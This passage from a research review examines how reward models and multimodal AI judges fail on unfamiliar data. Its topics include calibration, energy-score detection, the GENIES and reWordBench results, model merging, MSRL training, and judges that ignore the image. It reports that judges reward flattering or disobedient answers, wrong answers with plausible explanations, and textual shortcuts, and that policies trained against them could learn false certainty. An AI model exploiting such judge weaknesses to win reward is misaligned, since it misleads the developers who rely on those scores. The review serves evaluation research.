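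The paper also finds that the model families with the best calibration on ordinary images tended to stay well calibrated on unfamiliar ones. This is a reason to prefer a judge that is well calibrated on its source data, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration on the target. Using a transformer doesn't guarantee it either, since DeBERTa is also a transformer. Calibration figures from different studies are also hard to compare. In one set of image models, changing the number of confidence groups reversed the relationship between accuracy and measured calibration error.

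### The energy score as a warning

A developer could avoid some of these errors by flagging unfamiliar inputs before trusting the verdict. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method from image classification called the energy score. For two answers with scores r(A) and r(B), it is

E = −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Higher energy is meant to indicate less familiar input. Suppose one pair of answers scores 3 and 1, and another scores −1 and −3. The gap is 2 for each pair, so the judge's confidence is 88% for both. But the energy is about −3.1 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second, so the second looks less familiar.

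Training a classifier raises its output for a class on inputs that resemble examples of that class, so low outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar input. This inference is weaker for reward models, because their training constrains only the differences between scores for responses to the same request. The overall level of the scores can therefore vary between requests for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Two bad answers to an ordinary question may also both score low, making the question look unfamiliar when it isn't.

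LeVine and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar pair gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen familiar one, which ranges from 50% for guessing to 100% for perfect detection. The energy score reached 63% when they translated only the source texts, 73% when they translated only the summaries, and 77% when they translated both. If their other measure follows its usual definition, a threshold that accepted 95% of the English pairs would also have accepted about 71% of the pairs with translated summaries. Ordinary software can tell French from English almost perfectly, so the energy score missed an obvious difference. In the altered-word experiment, the judge's own confidence was an even worse detector.

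Even perfect detection of unfamiliar pairs would not give the developer the judge's error rate, and estimating that rate from unlabelled data is a separate problem. Translating the source texts made every pair unfamiliar but lowered the judge's accuracy by only 2 points, so rejecting all of those pairs would have discarded many correct verdicts.

### Following instructions or favouring familiar text

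A reward model sometimes achieves high accuracy on a new task by following a rule that its developer didn't intend. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of source and target datasets to find out which rules reward models carry over from one to the other. The pairs fall into eight categories. Six involve large jumps, for instance to another subject, language or level of difficulty. The other two test for the mistakes of relying on shortcuts and preferring human-like behaviour such as flattery.

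The main reward model used LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, and handled many of the large shifts well. After training on comparisons of Python programs, it picked the better answer to 84% of US history questions. This looks like evidence that the model had learned a general idea of following instructions.

In targeted tests, reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient answer when the prompt mentioned that it would earn money. In one simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The models also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models favoured responses that fit a persona common in internet text, whether or not those responses followed the instruction.

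A simple baseline is to always pick the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. Across the target datasets, the reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of items and with the correct verdict on only 66%. Perplexity therefore predicted the reward model's choices better than instruction-following did.

The cause is less clear. The reward model may have used low perplexity as a shortcut, since the better response had lower perplexity in 78% of source items for the large jumps. If so, it should have relied on perplexity most where the shortcut worked best in training, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation of about 0.2. They suggest, also on weak evidence, that training may instead pick out features common in pretraining data, such as an agreeable persona.

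Clymer and colleagues then assembled a benchmark of 15 shifts on which standard fine-tuning transferred poorly. It achieved 94% accuracy when source and target matched, but across the shifts it achieved only about a twelfth of the possible improvement over the perplexity baseline. The best alternative, which finds a direction in the model's internal state that separates good responses from bad ones, was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15. It was better calibrated than standard fine-tuning, but random guessing had the lowest calibration error.

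In a follow-up experiment, including just 6 target examples in a training set of 650 greatly improved the results for most of the shifts. A length shortcut was harder to correct, and a model trained on data where the better response was shorter still favoured short responses when 10% of its training examples showed the opposite. Larger models did better on the large jumps but, on average, no better on the targeted tests. A larger model may therefore seem to generalise better without having learned the intended rule.

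### Accuracy of current reward models

Later work on newer models confirms that a reward model can be highly accurate on familiar text but much less accurate elsewhere. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on items from RewardBench, a standard English benchmark, after changing them in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. In the original mathematics items, the correct answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always follows a heading marked "Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy in one case from above 95% to 73%. Some other changes reduced models' accuracy to below chance.

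Several of the changes were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program. Paraphrasing better represents everyday variation. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, it lowered accuracy by 5 points on ordinary chat and 12 points on safety items. They also trained a version with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Across all the changes, the penalty reduced the drop in chat accuracy from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the original items fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The penalty also helped against changes that had little in common with paraphrasing.

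Moving between English preference datasets causes problems too. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from smaller teacher models, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. To improve transfer, they penalised changes that moved a model's internal states too far from those of the original language model. This helped overall, but not in every case. One Qwen3 model beat its teacher by 0.3 points on the dataset it was trained for and by 4.7 on a second, but fell 2.6 points behind on a third. The datasets had different raters and labelling rules, so part of the failure may reflect a difference in standards.

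The language gap also persists in later tests. *M-RewardBench* (2024) covers 23 languages and finds a significant difference between English and the others. Reward models did better with good translations and in languages with more resources. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading recent reward model, beats the earlier baselines on this benchmark, though higher accuracy in other languages doesn't mean that the gap has closed. In *mR3* (2025), judges trained only on English had the best results on the English benchmark but underperformed on three multilingual ones.

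*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) finds that language model judges rank the same systems differently depending on the language of the test. A company that compared two chatbots in English could therefore choose the wrong one for its Thai customers.

### Confidence of current models

The evidence on confidence is less direct but somewhat more encouraging. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3 points for a reward model after its developers rescaled its confidence using labelled data from the same benchmark. Accuracy rose to 87% when they kept only the half of its verdicts with the largest score gaps. So a reward model's confidence can be very informative when labels from the relevant distribution are available, but a developer starting to move to a new modality doesn't have those labels.

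Changing the language now seems to harm calibration less than it did for the DeBERTa judge. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports results for 11 decision models in 14 languages. Their calibration errors ranged from 5.8 to 9.5 points in English and were at most 2 points higher when averaged over all 14 languages. The largest increase for a single language was from 5.9 points in English to 10.4 in Thai. Translating the summaries raised the DeBERTa judge's error by 5.5 points, although the models and test items are too different for a direct comparison. For language models answering questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds significantly better calibration in English than in any other tested language except French.

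Some training methods can produce much worse overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) tested language models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for correct answers. On six unfamiliar datasets, their stated confidence clustered near 100% regardless of accuracy, and answers given with 80–90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time. When the reward also depended on the quality of the stated confidence, that confidence stayed much closer to the models' accuracy. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but a generative judge rewarded only for correct verdicts could develop the same problem.

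Reward models can also make the models they train overconfident. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested OpenAssistant's DeBERTa judge alongside four current reward models. When they added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether each model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could judge correctly. The correlation was essentially zero for the DeBERTa judge and ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 for the newer models. The newer models did better, but a policy trained against any of them could still learn to sound certain when it is wrong.

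## Text preferences carried into a vision-language model

Training on text comparisons is most likely to help with pictures when the model is a vision-language model, which is a language model with an added image encoder. The same layers process text and pictures, so what they learn from text about good answers might also apply to answers about pictures. Researchers have tested this by merging the weights of existing models and by training a vision-language model on text comparisons before image comparisons.

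### Merging two models with a common ancestor

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, built a judge of answers about images without training anything. They started with Llama-3.2-Vision, which answers questions about images, and Tulu-2.5-RM, a reward model trained on text comparisons. Both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

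One of their methods, task arithmetic, subtracts the ancestor's weights from each descendant's. The result is a task vector, a list of every change that training made. The method then multiplies both task vectors by a constant k and adds them to the ancestor:

merged = ancestor + k × (vision-language − ancestor) + k × (reward − ancestor)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 in the vision-language model and 0.47 in the reward model. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, so with k = 1 the merged weight is 0.53. Adding the changes makes sense because both models started from the same network, so a given weight probably still does a similar job in each. Two networks trained from separate random starts may store the same feature in different places, in which case adding their weights would mix unrelated features.

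The changes can still interfere with each other. A refinement called DARE sets a random share of each task vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 60% of the changes, it multiplies the others by 2.5. Merged judges still worked well when DARE kept only 20% or 40% of the changes.

The finished judge takes its parts from different places:

- The image encoder and the adapter, which feeds the encoder's output into the language model, come unchanged from the vision-language model.
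- The transformer layers, which do most of the processing, are the merged ones.
- The word embeddings, which turn words into vectors, come mostly from the ancestor.
- The final layer, which produces the score, comes unchanged from the reward model.

This pair of models is a favourable case because Llama's developers froze the language model while training the adapter. The adapter therefore learned to work with the same layers that the reward model started from. Li and colleagues tried no other model family.

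The method needs no training, but Li and colleagues used 400 labelled comparisons from RLAIF-V, a dataset of answers about images, to choose k and the share of changes to keep. Even the best settings got only 52% to 58% of those comparisons right. The margin of error is about 5 points, so 400 pairs were barely enough to tell good settings from bad ones.

### Results with and without the picture

The main test was *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,250 pairs of answers about images. Of these, 749 mainly test for hallucination, where an answer describes something that isn't in the image. Another 318 involve reasoning, such as mathematics with diagrams, and 183 are general requests. Guessing would get 50% on each kind.

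| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reward model, no image | 43.2% | 31.4% | 54.1% | 38.9% |
| Caption, then text reward model | 44.8% | 37.8% | 57.2% | 43.8% |
| Vision-language model, prompted to compare | 33.3% | 38.4% | 56.6% | 42.9% |
| Best merge with Tulu-2.5-RM | 49.2% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Same merge, image removed | 44.8% | 38.3% | 58.8% | 44.5% |

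The merged judge did much better than either of the models it was merged from. The last row is an input-removal test, which scores the same items without the image to check whether the judge was using it. Without the image, the judge's score fell by 15.2 points, or about 190 correct verdicts, about 175 of them on hallucination pairs. So the merged judge used the image, mostly to catch false details. On general requests it was still no better than guessing.

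Captioning did worse than the merge, probably because the captions left out information the judge needed. Llama-3.2-Vision was given the question when it wrote the captions, but no indication of which detail the two answers would disagree about.

### Why a judge without the image does worse than chance

The text reward model scored 38.9% on 1,250 pairs. A judge that can't see the image might be expected to score about 50%, and the gap is far too large to be bad luck.

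The way the pairs were chosen probably explains much of the shortfall. For general requests and hallucinations, *VL-RewardBench* used four small vision-language models as judges and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. People then removed ambiguous or mislabelled pairs, which cut 3,785 candidates to 932. The reasoning pairs were not filtered by these models, and they are the only kind on which the text reward model scored above 50%. Its shortfall on hallucination pairs alone is as large as its shortfall on the whole benchmark.

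The filter explains a low score only if the text reward model tends to make the same mistakes as the four small models. This is an inference, but the examples in Li and colleagues' paper make it plausible. In one pair, which describes children playing football, the correct description mentions cars and an umbrella in the background, while the wrong one invents goalposts that "stand tall, ready for the players to score". Goalposts are the more likely detail at a football match, and the text reward model slightly preferred the wrong description. A reward model that favors plausible answers will often be wrong on pairs where the plausible answer is false. A simple preference for long answers is a less likely cause, because the benchmark's correct answers are shorter than the wrong ones about as often as they are longer.

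Vision-language models make these mistakes even though they can see the image. Qwen2-VL-72B, which is much larger than the models used in the filter, scored 39.5% on the benchmark. Google's Gemini 1.5 models were right on more than 95% of randomly sampled pairs with the same mix of tasks, but the better of them scored only 67.2% on the benchmark.

Text reward models also did worse than chance on TextVQA, which had no such filter, so the filter can't be the only cause. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs, such as signs. Li and colleagues had Llama-3.2-Vision write eight answers to each question and had each judge pick one. A random pick was correct 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the text reward model's pick. The merged judge in the table scored 58.8% with the image and 36.2% without it. Text reward models may do poorly here because the correct reading of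 a sign is often an odd name or number, while a wrong answer can look more like ordinary language, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Where the merge failed

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another text reward model, Tulu-3-RM. One of its merges scored 66.0% on VL-RewardBench, the highest of any merged judge. On TextVQA, however, it picked a correct answer only 28.3% of the time, even with the image available. A developer who chose this judge for its VL-RewardBench score would have ended up with much worse answers about signs than by picking at random. Tulu-3-RM scored only 27.4% on this task before merging, so the merge seems to have carried over its bad preferences along with its good ones.

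Results were also weak on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions with images. On the standard version, the Tulu-2.5-RM merge with the best VL-RewardBench score picked a correct answer 30.3% of the time with the image and 32.1% without it. All five merges with Tulu-2.5-RM did slightly better without the image. Li and colleagues suggest that judging these answers depends more on whether the written reasoning is coherent than on the picture. But a random pick was correct 29.2% of the time, so none of these judges did much better than chance, with or without the image. Better judges can help on MMMU-Pro. *VL-RewardBench* reports that accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5% when GPT-4o chose among eight answers from another vision-language model.

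### Training on text before pictures

MSRL, the training method of Wang and colleagues, spends more effort on the transfer. Their judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and most of its training is reinforcement learning. For each comparison it makes eight attempts, which earn a reward for the correct verdict and another for following the required format. The training has three stages:

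1. The judge learns from text alone. It first imitates 40,000 comparisons with written explanations, then does reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences.
2. The judge practises on about 20,000 comparisons in which captions replace the images and videos. It then learns to produce the same caption and reasoning when it receives the actual image or video. For this step, the caption-trained judge writes several explanations, and the training uses the most confident one that agrees with the majority verdict.
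3. The judge does reinforcement learning on about 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

On VL-RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained only on the multimodal comparisons scored 66.6%, and the MSRL judge scored 75.9%. Wang and colleagues also trained versions with one part missing:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full MSRL | 75.9% |
| Without the captioned comparisons | 74.3% |
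| Without the step from captions to pictures | 73.4% |
| Without the multimodal stage | 72.6% |
| Without the text stage | 68.8% |
| Multimodal comparisons only | 66.6% |

These scores are averages of the three domain accuracies, so the 183 general pairs count as much as the 749 hallucination pairs. If every pair counts equally, as in the overall figures for the merged judges, accuracy rises from about 70.4% to 76.8%, which is still a clear gain but 6 points instead of 9.

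Removing the text stage lowered the judge's score the most, by 7 points, which suggests that the judge learned something from text comparisons that helps it assess answers to image questions. But removing that stage also removed the 40,000 explained examples from which the judge learned to lay out its reasoning, so some of the drop may come from losing those examples rather than the 400,000 preferences.

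None of the versions in the table learned from text preferences alone. Even the version without the multimodal stage had trained on the captioned comparisons, whose roughly 20,000 labels for image and video tasks came from the original multimodal datasets.

The captioned stage also shows how much a good caption can preserve. Wang and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's captions, and a judge from this stage scored 75.5% on that version. The captioning route in the merging experiment scored 43.8%. Both the judges and the captions differ, so the gap doesn't measure caption quality alone. Still, the earlier route's low score isn't evidence that captions in general lose the information a judge needs.

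### Whether judging is one skill across modalities

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can learn the core ability to reason about preferences from text and then transfer it to other modalities, so pictures would require only limited extra training. In support, they report that MSRL beat ordinary training at every model size they tried, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and on generated pictures and video as well as on answers about images.

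The text stage added 12.7 points on general requests, but only 4.8 on hallucinations and 4.0 on reasoning. Text comparisons may mainly have taught the judge what people want from an answer, and less about how to check an answer against a picture. However, there were so few general pairs that 12.7 points is only about 23 verdicts.

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer from text alone more directly. Zhang and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a reward model on one dataset at a time, including some datasets with no images. One of their tests was *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a benchmark of 5,211 expert-labelled comparisons about knowledge, safety, visual questions and other areas. Models trained on the four text datasets that Zhang and colleagues kept for later use scored 68% to 71%, and no model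 trained on a multimodal dataset scored above 70%.

On the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, by contrast, judges trained on the text datasets got only 58% to 63% right, while judges trained on the three best multimodal datasets got 78% to 96%. The best merge with Tulu-2.5-RM got a similar 62%, but one with Tulu-3-RM got 74%, close to the weakest of the three multimodal results. The multimodal datasets may have had an unfair advantage, since VL-RewardBench took some of its hallucination pairs from RLAIF-V, one of those datasets. Even so, the gap is large, which suggests that training on text preferences alone does little to teach a judge to check what is in the picture.

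According to Zhang and colleagues, the text datasets did well on the other benchmark because they contain a lot of safety and mathematics content. A judge can often recognise a dangerous instruction or an algebra mistake from the words alone, so success in those areas is weak evidence that it can judge pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for transfer in the opposite direction and found none. A judge trained on all seven of their datasets did no better on two text benchmarks than the same model trained only on the four text datasets. Ordinary language models of about the same size, trained on the same text, did better than both. They therefore recommend separate judges for text and images.

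Training on pictures did not improve the judge's performance on text, although it should have if judging were a single skill shared across modalities. This result counts against the strong version of Wang and colleagues' claim, but it doesn't rule out a shared skill, because the text datasets may already have taught the judge everything the multimodal ones could add. The evidence better fits a judge that learns several things at once, only some of which depend on the modality.

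### What average accuracy leaves out

Two reward models with the same average accuracy can have learned different rules. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small scoring layers on top of a frozen vision-language model. They used web captions and copies altered to include a mistake, such as calling a red fence blue, instead of human preferences. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of these captions had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

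They then retrained a scoring layer on mistakes made by the model whose captions it would judge. The new layer scored lower on every reward benchmark, but choosing captions with it reduced hallucinations by 5.1 points. Their method, used with the largest model they tried, also beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench. A high score on that benchmark therefore doesn't require human preferences from text or any other source, and it may mostly reflect the ability to spot false details.

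Much less is known about whether these judges' confidence is justified. A judge's confidence in the answer it picks is never below 50%, so a text reward model that is right 38.9% of the time must be overconfident by at least 11 percentage points on average. On the hallucination pairs, the minimum is almost 19 points. These figures apply only to the benchmark, whose pairs were selected because other models got them wrong. It can't be used to estimate how often a verdict given at 80% confidence would be right in ordinary use.

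Another problem with merging is that no step fits the size of the score gaps to human choices. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a question about what is left on a tray, Tulu-2.5-RM gave 65% confidence to the wrong answer, and its best merge gave 88% to the right one. They note that the more advanced merging methods usually produced larger gaps, and therefore higher confidence, than simply averaging the weights, but they did not check whether accuracy rose to match.

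MSRL has a different weakness: it rewards correct verdicts but not calibrated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* found that such training made question-answering models badly overconfident on unfamiliar data. Choosing the most confident explanation as a training example could add to this overconfidence. Taking a majority vote over 16 judgments raised MSRL's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5%. The split of those votes could also measure confidence, but Wang and colleagues report only the accuracy.

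Zhang and colleagues used confidence to combine two reward models. They gave more weight to the model with larger average score gaps, reasoning that larger gaps indicate a better judge. This combination averaged 80.4% across their multimodal benchmarks, compared with 82.6% for a plain average of the two models' scores.

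## Reward models that are given an image and ignore it

A reward model trained on comparisons that include images may still ignore them. If the wording of two answers is enough to predict which one the dataset prefers, the model can learn to choose correctly without checking either answer against the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues found this problem in three existing datasets. They attribute to it much of the accuracy that reward models lose when they are trained on one dataset and tested on another, even though all three consist of questions and answers about images.

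### Three judges tested on three datasets

The datasets differ mainly in where their preferences come from:

- For VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V rated four answers to each of about 79,000 training instructions.
- For POVID, the developers took good answers to about 16,000 instructions and inserted errors to create the rejected versions.
- For RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in model-written answers to about 5,000 instructions.

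Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the three datasets, starting each time from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They then tested every reward model on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
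| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The judges averaged 91.4% on the dataset each was trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The POVID judge made no mistakes on POVID but did no better than chance on RLHF-V.

The amount of training data explains little of this. A judge trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, almost the same as the 79.3% of the judge trained on all 79,000. Differences in the datasets' standards may explain some of the losses, since GPT-4V's ratings probably reflect more than factual accuracy. But in both POVID and RLHF-V the preferred answer is the one with fewer errors, and the transfer from POVID to RLHF-V was the worst of the six.

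### Training and testing without the image

Li and colleagues next applied the input-removal test, removing the images during training, testing or both. They tested each judge in this table on held-out pairs from its own dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
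| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

On familiar data, a judge that had never received an image scored within 1.2 points of one that always received them. High accuracy on such data is therefore no evidence that a judge uses the image.

The bottom row tests the ordinary judges. Without images, they kept about 93% of their advantage over guessing. This doesn't prove that they ignore an image when they have one. A judge might use the image when it has one and rely on the wording when it doesn't, and on these datasets both methods usually lead to the same verdict. To find out whether a judge ignores the image, researchers need pairs in which the wording favors the wrong answer.

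### Measuring reliance on the text

Li and colleagues found such pairs with the text-only judges, whose high accuracy did not carry over to the other datasets. Their measure, shortcut-failure degradation, uses two judges trained on the same data, one with images and one without. It equals the image judge's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs that the text-only judge gets right, minus its accuracy on those that the text-only judge gets wrong.

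Suppose the test set has 100 pairs:

| Text-only judge's verdict | Pairs | Judge with images correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Wrong | 40 | 18 | 45% |

The judge with images is 69% accurate overall, and the measure is 85 − 45 = 40 points. The measure would be 100 points if this judge always gave the same verdict as the text-only judge, and zero if its errors were unrelated to the text-only judge's errors.

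Across the six transfers, the actual values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The judges always had the images, but their accuracy depended heavily on whether a judge without images would have been right.

The measure Li and colleagues present for isolating reliance on text probably overstates it. Some pairs are difficult or mislabeled, and two judges can both fail on them for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. Comparing two separately trained judges that both use the image would show how much their failures overlap without the shortcut.

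### How inserted errors became a shortcut

The POVID judge's perfect score came partly from how the dataset was built. The inserted errors often added descriptive details unrelated to the question. If the question is what colour a bus is, the good answer might be "The bus is red", and the altered one "The bus is red, and a man with an umbrella is waiting beside it". The judge is supposed to check whether the man is there, but it can reach the same verdict by marking down any answer that adds irrelevant description. Li and colleagues conclude that their judges learned to do this. When they slightly modified both answers in one pair, neither the judge with the image nor the text-only judge scored the correct answer higher. One constructed example proves little, but a text-only judge could hardly score 99.5% unless the altered answers were recognisable from their wording.

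This shortcut may also explain the failure on RLHF-V. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training comparisons, but in only 31.5% of POVID's. A judge that penalises extra detail will often reject the answer people preferred in RLHF-V. Length can't be the whole shortcut, because always choosing the shorter answer would be right on at most 68.5% of POVID's training comparisons, and the text-only judges lost little accuracy when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets.

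Other ways of producing wrong answers also create shortcuts. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, also by Li and colleagues, tested using the caption of a different image as the wrong answer. The scoring layer trained this way reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model. When people had written the right captions and a model had written the wrong ones, the scoring layer got 36% on the benchmark, well below chance. Changing one fact in the original caption worked better, because it keeps the author, the style and usually the length the same. Even then, on one length-sensitive part of the benchmark, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 99.8% and one with 8 billion scored about 19%.

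Including an image in training isn't enough to teach a model to use it if the text already contains the answer. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports an experiment on models that answer questions about images. In one version, the training prompts included both the image and a caption from which the model could read the answer. The model answered 97% to 99% of training questions correctly but did not learn the visual skill the task was meant to teach.

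### Giving more weight to pairs where the text misleads

Li and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every shortcut from a dataset, since people may not even notice many of them. Their remedy, shortcut-aware training, changes how much each comparison counts:

1. Start with two identical reward models. One trains on the full comparisons, and the other trains on the same comparisons without images.
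2. For each comparison, calculate the loss of the model with images, L, and the loss of the text-only model, Lₜ.
3. Calculate a weight, w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).
4. Multiply the loss of the model with images by w before updating it.
5. Discard the text-only model when training ends. The finished judge costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

Suppose the model with images gives both answers the same score, so its loss is 0.69. If the text-only model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is about 0.15. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, its loss is 2.13 and the weight is about 0.75. The comparison that the text-only model gets wrong therefore counts almost five times as much.

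This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation decreased in all six transfers. Smaller versions of the model also improved, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 4 billion.

The shortcut-aware judges were also better at choosing answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, a judge picked one, and GPT-4o scored it. The shortcut-aware judges beat the ordinary ones in all nine comparisons. Some ordinary judges gave worse results than no selection. The RLHF-V judge, for example, lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9, while its shortcut-aware version raised it to 44.5.

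A gap of almost 12 points between familiar and unfamiliar data remains. The method can only reweight comparisons that the dataset contains, so some of them must have misleading text and a correct label. A mislabelled pair can also get a high weight, because the text-only model fails on it too. The developer also has to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. If a judge relied on the background of a photograph, a text-only model wouldn't reveal it, and the developer would need a second model given only backgrounds. Giving the judge more visual detail, by dividing each image into as many as 12 pieces instead of 6, barely changed its reliance on text.

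Reweighting also affects a shortcut-aware reward model's confidence. Training gives misleading pairs extra weight, so the model's predicted probabilities may need recalibrating even on familiar data.

### Whether newer judges still pass without the image

Many current judges are general vision-language models prompted to compare answers, so they haven't learned the quirks of one preference dataset. They can still get most of their accuracy from the text. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the images from two benchmarks of human preferences, VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge.

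| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |

Zou and colleagues describe the judges as nearly blind to images. That description fits GPT-4o's result on MLLM-as-a-Judge, where GPT-4o lost only 6% of its advantage over guessing when the image was removed. The description is too strong for VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o lost 3.2 points of its 11.1-point advantage, or 29%. A small drop is easy to misread when the judge wasn't far above chance even with the image.

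They trace the problem to a preference for informative answers, meaning those with more explanation and detail. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs when people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. Its overall accuracy looked respectable because pairs of the second kind made up only 32% of the benchmark. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 56%. Length explains only part of this, since the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pairs was still 44.6 points when the answers were of similar length.

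A model can make these errors even when it perceives the image correctly. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the name of a park that the photograph doesn't show. The model says so when asked directly, but as a judge it prefers an answer that invents a name. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the same failure, in which the judge relies on the plausible response despite having perceived the image correctly. A model's score on visual questions is therefore weak evidence of how it will judge other models' answers.

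In Zou and colleagues' remedy, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrections into a reference, and compares the original answers with that reference. With this method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to only 45.3%.

Models released since then vary widely. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models grade single answers from 1 to 10, before and after replacing the image with a black one. They measured each judge's drop in score as a fraction of the largest possible drop. A fall from 9 to 5, for example, is 4 of a possible 8 points, or 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68, but GPT-5.1 averaged only 0.19 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.05. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained to judge, scored 0.15. Prompting judges to inspect every input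 modestly improved their overall reliability on the benchmark.

How much a judge relies on the image also depends on the task. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) tested an untrained Qwen3-VL judge on image editing and visual reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to chance when the image was blank or came from another item. A judge can infer less from the text in image editing, because the outputs it compares are images.

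A judge can change its verdict when given an image without using the image correctly. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested judges on sentences that could be figurative or literal, with and without an image depicting one of the meanings. Adding the image changed one judge's verdict on 86 sentences, but only 43 of those changes were towards the meaning in the image, which is the half expected from random changes. A useful test therefore has to check the direction of the changes as well as how often they occur.

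Even judges that use the image can give too much weight to text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, to accept or reject answers about medical images, charts and other pictures. They also tested 11 of the models with blank images, each under four conditions. The blank image made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of the 44 combinations.

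Adding an ordinary explanation to a wrong answer reduced judges' average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7%. The explanations also made judges reject fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, which hid most of the drop in rejections of wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when explanations were present. Telling judges to be conservative helped some models a great deal and others not at all. To know whether a judge catches visual errors, a developer needs to measure how often it rejects wrong answers that come with the kind of explanation it will be given in use.

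## Scoring generated images and video

When the output is a picture or a video, the standard for judging it changes as well as the input. The judges in the last two sections compared written answers about images, which people want to be correct and useful, like any other text. When people compare two generated pictures of a dog, they also consider lighting, anatomy, composition and realism, and they check whether each picture shows what the prompt (the written description) asked for. Only the check against the prompt has a close counterpart in text preferences, so comparing essays doesn't teach a model to judge the other qualities, such as whether the dog has four legs.

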